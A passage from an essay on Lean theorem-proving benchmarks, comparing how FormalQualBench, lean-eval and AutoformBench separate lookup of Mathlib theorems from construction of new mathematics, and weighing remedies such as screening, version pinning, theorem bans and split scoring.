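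This uncertainty disappears at 100%, because a prover with a perfect score must have solved every problem that needs construction. At least one ProofBench problem needs a great deal of it, an exercise from Hartshorne's textbook for which Aristotle built hundreds of lines of dimension theory. AlephProver failed to solve this exercise four times with a spending limit of $75, but solved it for $113 with a limit of $500. However, a perfect score doesn't show how many of the other 99 problems need as much construction, and it can't distinguish between the four entrants that have one.

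The two sides disagree about what counts as constructing new mathematics, as well as about what to measure. A defender of lookup can argue that constructing new mathematics includes recognising a known theorem in an unfamiliar problem, and that dividing problems into two groups hides this. That is a fair objection to a strict division, but it doesn't justify reporting a single score for both groups.

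### Problems beyond the library

The most direct remedy is to choose problems for which Mathlib has no matching theorem. Three recent benchmarks move in this direction. *FormalQualBench*, from the company Math Inc., contains theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams. Lean's developers run lean-eval, a public leaderboard for hard theorems. AutoformBench gives a prover definitions and a theorem from an advanced course or paper. Their selection criteria and rules differ:

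| Benchmark | How the authors choose problems | What a proof may use | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalQualBench | By level | Any Mathlib theorem, with only Lean's three standard axioms | 10 of 23, in May 2026 |
| lean-eval | Hard theorems that need little beyond Mathlib's definitions to state | Mathlib, the entrant's own lemmas and some outside libraries | 264 solved, undated |
| AutoformBench | Material beyond what Mathlib directly covers | Mathlib and the prover's own definitions and lemmas | 281 of 341, in November 2026 |

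Only AutoformBench makes distance from Mathlib an explicit criterion. FormalQualBench's README doesn't mention a check for matching theorems, and its problems vary widely in how much work they need. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) reports the best result in the table. Its system writes a plan of intermediate statements and revises it when one fails. For a theorem of Burnside's about permutation groups, the plan grew from 6 statements to 32. Another problem needed only two statements in each of eight runs and took about 13 minutes on average. Such a short plan suggests that some of the 23 theorems are much closer to Mathlib than others, though it doesn't prove that the system looked up the answer.

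The lean-eval organisers screened problems differently, usually dropping any that Aristotle solved in a single query. This should have removed most simple lookups, because Aristotle would probably have found a matching Mathlib theorem. The organisers also prefer problems with a published solution in ordinary language. The leading entrant, Axiom Prover, has solved problems including Milnor's theorem that exotic seven-dimensional spheres exist and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Wang and Zahl had already proved. Such proofs take much more than citing Mathlib, but the prover may be drawing on a published argument. In an earlier copy of Lean's leaderboard, ByteDance's Seed Prover was first with 45 problems solved, when the benchmark may have had fewer problems.

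Lean's instructions allow solutions to use Mathlib freely and to import three other collections, called Lean Pool, CFSG and Stacks. *Lean Pool* preserves 129 formalisation projects, with 900,009 lines of Lean, that fall outside Mathlib's scope. So even when Mathlib can't settle a problem, another collection may contain a matching theorem that a prover is allowed to cite. CFSG is the usual abbreviation for the classification of finite simple groups, and one lean-eval problem, the Gorenstein–Walter theorem, is a step in that classification. If the CFSG library came to include the theorem, later entrants could import it, although imports from CFSG and Stacks currently fail a compatibility check.

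AutoformBench provides the best evidence of construction, because Arnal and colleagues traced which of the prover's own definitions and lemmas each accepted proof uses. Of GPT-6 Astra's 281 solutions, 261 use new lemmas and 206 use new definitions. The median solution has 300 lines of code that the proof uses, and across all solutions, 94% of such code is outside the proofs of the target statements. Only 20 solutions use nothing beyond the target proofs, and some of those could be lookups or just short arguments.

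Finding theorems by search was not the main obstacle either. On a sample of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools and 44 without the search tool Loogle. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 36 to 38 with all its tools and 35 without Loogle. Both models could still look through files and test code, so they had other ways to find or check a lemma. Without Loogle or any tool for running Lean, each solved one task.

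All this code shows that the models built a formal theory, but not that they found the mathematical argument, because they normally receive the textbook's proof. Arnal and colleagues tested how much the proof helps by withholding it. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 and 133, differences small enough to be due to chance. Arnal and colleagues attribute the small differences to how much mathematics the models already know. The sources are public lecture notes, books and papers, so a model may well remember the argument even when it has to write all the Lean itself. A high score on AutoformBench is strong evidence that a prover can turn known mathematics into Lean beyond what the library covers, and much weaker evidence that it can invent an argument.

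### What other remedies cost

Authors who want to keep a wider range of problems can run `exact?` on every statement and remove those it closes. This takes little effort, but it misses stronger theorems such as Dirichlet's, and authors have to repeat it for each new version of Mathlib they adopt. It also removes the problems that someone testing an assistant would want. Screening with a full prover, as in lean-eval, catches more but also removes short constructions. It also puts that prover at a disadvantage on the leaderboard, as lean-eval's organisers point out for Aristotle.

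Fixing the version of Mathlib keeps later additions from turning a construction problem into a lookup. FormalProofBench does this, which also gives all models the same library. But not every entrant can work with the fixed version. Vals AI checks Aristotle's proofs against a newer Lean and a different Mathlib from those it uses for language models. lean-eval supports two versions at once and checks that every statement compiles in both, but not that it means the same thing in both. A fixed version also becomes less like the library people use, and it doesn't stop a model trained on a later Mathlib from writing out, from memory, the proof of a theorem that the fixed version lacks.

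A benchmark could also forbid the theorem that makes a problem trivial, together with everything in the library that depends on it. A prover can get around such a ban with equivalent or nearly equivalent lemmas. Suppose the exercise is to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 5 on division by 6, and the benchmark forbids Dirichlet's theorem and its consequences. Mathlib's proof of Dirichlet's theorem has four steps, and the results of the earlier steps don't depend on the finished theorem. A prover could cite them, write out the last step again, and pass the check without finding the elementary argument that uses 6·n! − 1. The benchmark could ban those results too, but there is no natural place to stop, because they rest on the theory of L-functions, which rests on ordinary analysis.

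A ban can also reject legitimate mathematics. Banning Dirichlet's theorem would rule out the proof that uses it to show that infinitely many primes are not sums of two squares, although most mathematicians would give that proof full marks. Banning a theorem's consequences can also be unfair, because what counts as a consequence depends on how contributors wrote the library's proofs. If someone shortens the proof of a minor lemma by citing Dirichlet's theorem, the lemma becomes a forbidden consequence. A prover whose `simp` call uses that lemma would then fail, although its own argument is elementary.

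Using fresh definitions makes it harder for provers to cite a matching theorem, without the benchmark having to ban any. Provers did worse on TaoBench's fresh definitions, but partly because they also lost ordinary supporting lemmas. Authors can supply those lemmas, but this makes the problem file longer and adds another chance of mistakes. They also have to check that the new version is still the same exercise. AutoformBench uses a milder form of this approach, with targets that depend on both the library's definitions and new ones. Among the tasks GPT-6 Astra solved, the median target depends on five local declarations that take up 22 lines. This is closer to how people extend a library than replacing the natural numbers entirely would be.

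Keeping problems private gives some protection against memorised solutions, but it doesn't stop a model from looking up the matching theorem in Mathlib. The language models on ProofBench have no internet access during the test, but Vals AI could not turn off Aristotle's web search. Aristotle searched the web on 60 of the 100 problems and solved all of the other 40 without it.

Privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which proofs are lookups. ProofBench also has a public set of 100 problems, and researchers could run provers on it and examine the proofs. lean-eval encourages entrants to let it publish their proofs two months after acceptance. This lets others study them, but the proofs may then enter the training data of later models.

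Where the proofs are available, people can read a random sample and classify each one. Of these remedies, only this one shows what a prover did, although it can't show whether the prover remembered an argument or could have managed without the library theorem. Reviewers would need a written rule for borderline cases such as the exercise on separated schemes, and at least two of them should read each proof. The sample also has to be fairly large. If 15 of 50 proofs are lookups, the share among all accepted proofs could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. Such a review is feasible, since Arnal and colleagues compared 234 accepted proofs by hand to see whether repeated runs used the same mathematical argument.

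Reporting lookup and construction separately seems the best of these options, because it gives each side the measurement it wants without removing any problems. Before the test, authors could label each problem by whether the fixed version of Mathlib has a matching theorem, then publish a score for each group along with the overall score. Arnal and colleagues already divide results by type of problem, reporting an average success rate of 66.4% on tasks with one proof to fill in and 32.5% on tasks with several.

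The labels would describe the problems rather than the proofs, since a prover may construct an argument even when a lookup is available. Reviewing a sample of proofs would show how often that happens. Moving to a newer Mathlib would also require updating the labels.

Scores are less certain for smaller groups of problems. In the invented example, prover A solves 28 of the 70 construction problems and B solves 35, a gap that chance could easily produce. If the two provers' results were independent, a benchmark would need about 385 construction problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between solve rates of 40% and 50%. It would need fewer if both provers tended to solve the same problems, as the models on AutoformBench do. AutoformBench, with 341 tasks, is large enough for such comparisons, but FormalQualBench is far too small, with only 23 theorems.
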